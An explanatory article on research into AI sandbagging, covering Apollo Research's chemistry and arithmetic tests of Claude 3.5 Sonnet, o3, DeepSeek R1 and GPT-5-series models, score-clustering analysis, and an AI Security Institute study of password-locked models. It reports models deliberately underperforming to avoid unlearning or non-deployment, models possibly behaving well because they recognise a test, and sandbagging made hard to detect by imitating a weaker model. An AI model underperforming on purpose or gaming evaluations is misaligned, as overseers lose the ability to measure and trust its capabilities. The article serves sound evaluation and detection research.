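Written reasoning also seems to help models sandbag. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't consistently underperform in Apollo's follow-up. Even after Apollo replaced the three-digit multiplications with one-digit additions and simplified the other subjects, the model underperformed only slightly. To sandbag without writing anything down, a model has to find the right answer and decide to give a wrong one in a single step.

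### Why averages can hide a cluster

Most tax studies estimate the counterfactual distribution by fitting a curve, but researchers testing a language model can observe it directly by running the same model without the limit or with the limit reversed. An average score, or the share of runs that stay within the limit, doesn't show whether scores bunch just below the limit.

Consider 100 runs of a ten-question test by a model that normally gets everything right.

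| Behavior | Average score | Share of runs at or below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gets five right in 40 runs | 80% | 40% |
| Gets none right in 20 runs | 80% | 20% |
| Gets none right in 40 runs | 60% | 40% |

Only the model in the top row bunches at the limit, but it has the same average as the next model and the same share of low scores as the last one. A researcher can use both figures together to calculate the average score of the low-scoring runs. In the top row, the 60 perfect runs contribute 60 points to the average of 80, so the other 40 runs must have averaged (80 − 60) / 0.4 = 50%.

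This matters for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Apollo and OpenAI gave it a similar chemistry test for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published that September. The study mainly examined a training method that greatly reduced deceptive behavior without eliminating it, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page. The results described here are from o3 before that training.

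In the study's wider runs, with 200 samples per condition, a bare prompt with the usual warning lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. If o3 normally got everything right, about 42 samples scoring exactly 50% would produce that drop, but so would about 21 samples with no correct answers. Either group would be easy to see in a histogram, but the average can't distinguish between them.

### Obedience or avoidance

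The clearest evidence of a model aiming for the limit comes from DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson gave R1 and o3 a version of Apollo's test with arithmetic questions as easy as 5 + 3. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When low scores had the bad consequence instead, R1 scored too low in only 5 of 432 runs.

In one run, R1 solved all ten questions, worked out that 50% meant five correct answers, and concluded that it had to get at least five wrong. In another, it planned to answer exactly five correctly. These plans suggest a spike at exactly 50%, because the rule penalized only scores above that. Two examples can't show how often R1 did this, and the 60.5% would be the same if it had got every answer wrong. But there were enough runs to check for a spike. In one variation, R1 sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs. If those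 50 were spread evenly from zero to five correct answers, there would be about eight at each score, so a spike at five would stand out.

R1's reasoning also suggests why it sandbagged. R1 was told in the prompt that the developers wanted to see whether it could be deployed, and in the documentation that they wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. It often seemed unsure what the user wanted, and sometimes concluded that the goal was to be deployed, so it was supposed to score 50% or less.

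To test this explanation, Aditya and Gerson tried to make the user's wishes clearer without telling the model not to sandbag.

1. They removed the sentence about deployment from the prompt, made the documentation longer, and added a comment above the rule saying that it was for developers only.
2. In a separate version, they moved the rule to a list of past changes to the documentation. A note there explained that the rule still applied but that models shouldn't see it during testing.

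With these changes, sandbagging fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. When the prompt instead added only that the goal was to measure the model's maximum mathematical ability, R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the new sentence but then gave priority to the documentation.

The version with the list of changes is the better test. The developer-only comment could be read as an instruction to ignore the rule, but the list left the consequence in force, so a model trying to avoid it still had a reason to score low. But if o3 was trying both to avoid unlearning and to follow the user's wishes, making those wishes clearer could have been enough for it to put them first.

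The 2025 study, by contrast, had found that neither obedience nor trying to satisfy an imagined grader fully explained o3's sandbagging, and that o3 seemed to be at least partly avoiding the consequences. The wider runs included prompts that didn't mention deployment, which removed the conflict that had confused R1.

| Prompt | Result of a high score | Drop in o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instructions | No deployment, and unlearning | 10.6 points |
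| Says that this is a test of capabilities | No deployment, and unlearning | 9.9 points |
| Also asks for maximum performance | Unlearning only | 14.4 points |
| Also asks for maximum performance | No deployment only | 5.1 points |

Across seven prompts, o3's scores showed no statistically significant drop when a high score led to something else, such as an updated spreadsheet, lost points or a change in EU regulation. If o3 had treated any warning about high scores as a request to score low, it should have scored lower in those cases too.

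These results make it hard to explain o3's behavior by confusion alone. Aditya and Gerson had been less confident about o3 than about R1 because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning. They still wrote in their post that confusion fully explains both models' behavior, but one of the pair has since called that wording an oversight. The Apollo side argues only that avoiding the consequences explains some of o3's sandbagging.

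They still disagree about how much the added clarifications prove. One objection is that enough changes to the prompt can make almost any bad behavior disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence about the motive. That worry is reasonable in general, but Aditya and Gerson developed their changes on R1 and then applied them to o3 unchanged. For R1, confusion seems the most likely explanation, since both the clarifications and the written reasoning point to it.

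A later post by the same group, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, suggests why a model might make this mistake. During reinforcement learning, the documents a model finds are usually relevant to its task, so it may learn to treat a surprising one as an instruction. The post uses the term misalignment only for cases where a model knows it is acting against the user's intent, so a model that sandbags because it thinks the user wants a low score is mistaken rather than misaligned.

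Some models may instead be trying to guess what will earn a good grade. OpenAI describes a different test in which a model filling in a survey tried to work out which answer would be marked correct. In research published in July 2026, Apollo Research found that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more inclined to seek reward.

A model could stop at five correct answers out of ten to keep its skills, or because it interprets the prompt as a request to score at most 50%. A histogram of scores wouldn't distinguish between these motives. Changing the consequences and the instructions, as both groups did, gives better evidence.

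### Tests of newer models

Apollo Research has repeated tests of this kind before several major releases. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo also found sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and low rates of it in GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card from April 2026, it answered 99.6% of questions correctly on one test even though it had an incentive to score below 50%. Each run at or below 50% loses at least 50 points, so at most 0.8% of runs (0.4 / 50) could have clustered there. On two other versions of the test, GPT-5.5 got everything right with and without the incentive.

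GPT-5.5 may have behaved well because it recognized the test. In 52% of the samples with an incentive to score low, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this was a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. In some of its reasoning, it called the test a sandbagging test. But this awareness doesn't prove that a model is behaving well because it is being tested. When Apollo Research looked at GPT-5's results one test at a time, samples that mentioned being tested were generally no more or less deceptive than the others.

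GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy didn't drop either when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, from July 2026, reports that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples across Apollo's tests, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the awareness may just have become harder to see. In one sandbagging test, Sol completely misidentified the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Sol is therefore less likely to have performed well just to pass a sandbagging test, but a model that misunderstands a test may also not be responding to the incentive the researchers meant to give it.

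### Hidden skills without a stated limit

A model can sandbag without being given a score limit, and then there is no particular score for its results to cluster below. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. Some of the models performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers deliberately trained this underperformance into the models, whereas Claude, R1 and o3 were responding to a rule they had read.

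The final round had five models, two of which were sandbagging. The second team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, examining the models' internal activity and trying different prompts, but it classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classified the other three as sandbagging. Once it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

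The sandbagging models were harder to detect when they had been trained to imitate a weaker model's answers. Van der Weij and colleagues had achieved only mediocre success with this kind of imitation. If it works well, the scores look like those of an honest but less capable model, so neither a histogram nor an unusually low score would reveal the sandbagging.

Recovering the hidden skill was easier than detecting that a model had hidden it. After training on a single correct example from the test, all the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution for now, but warn that it may work less well on a model that decides for itself to underperform.
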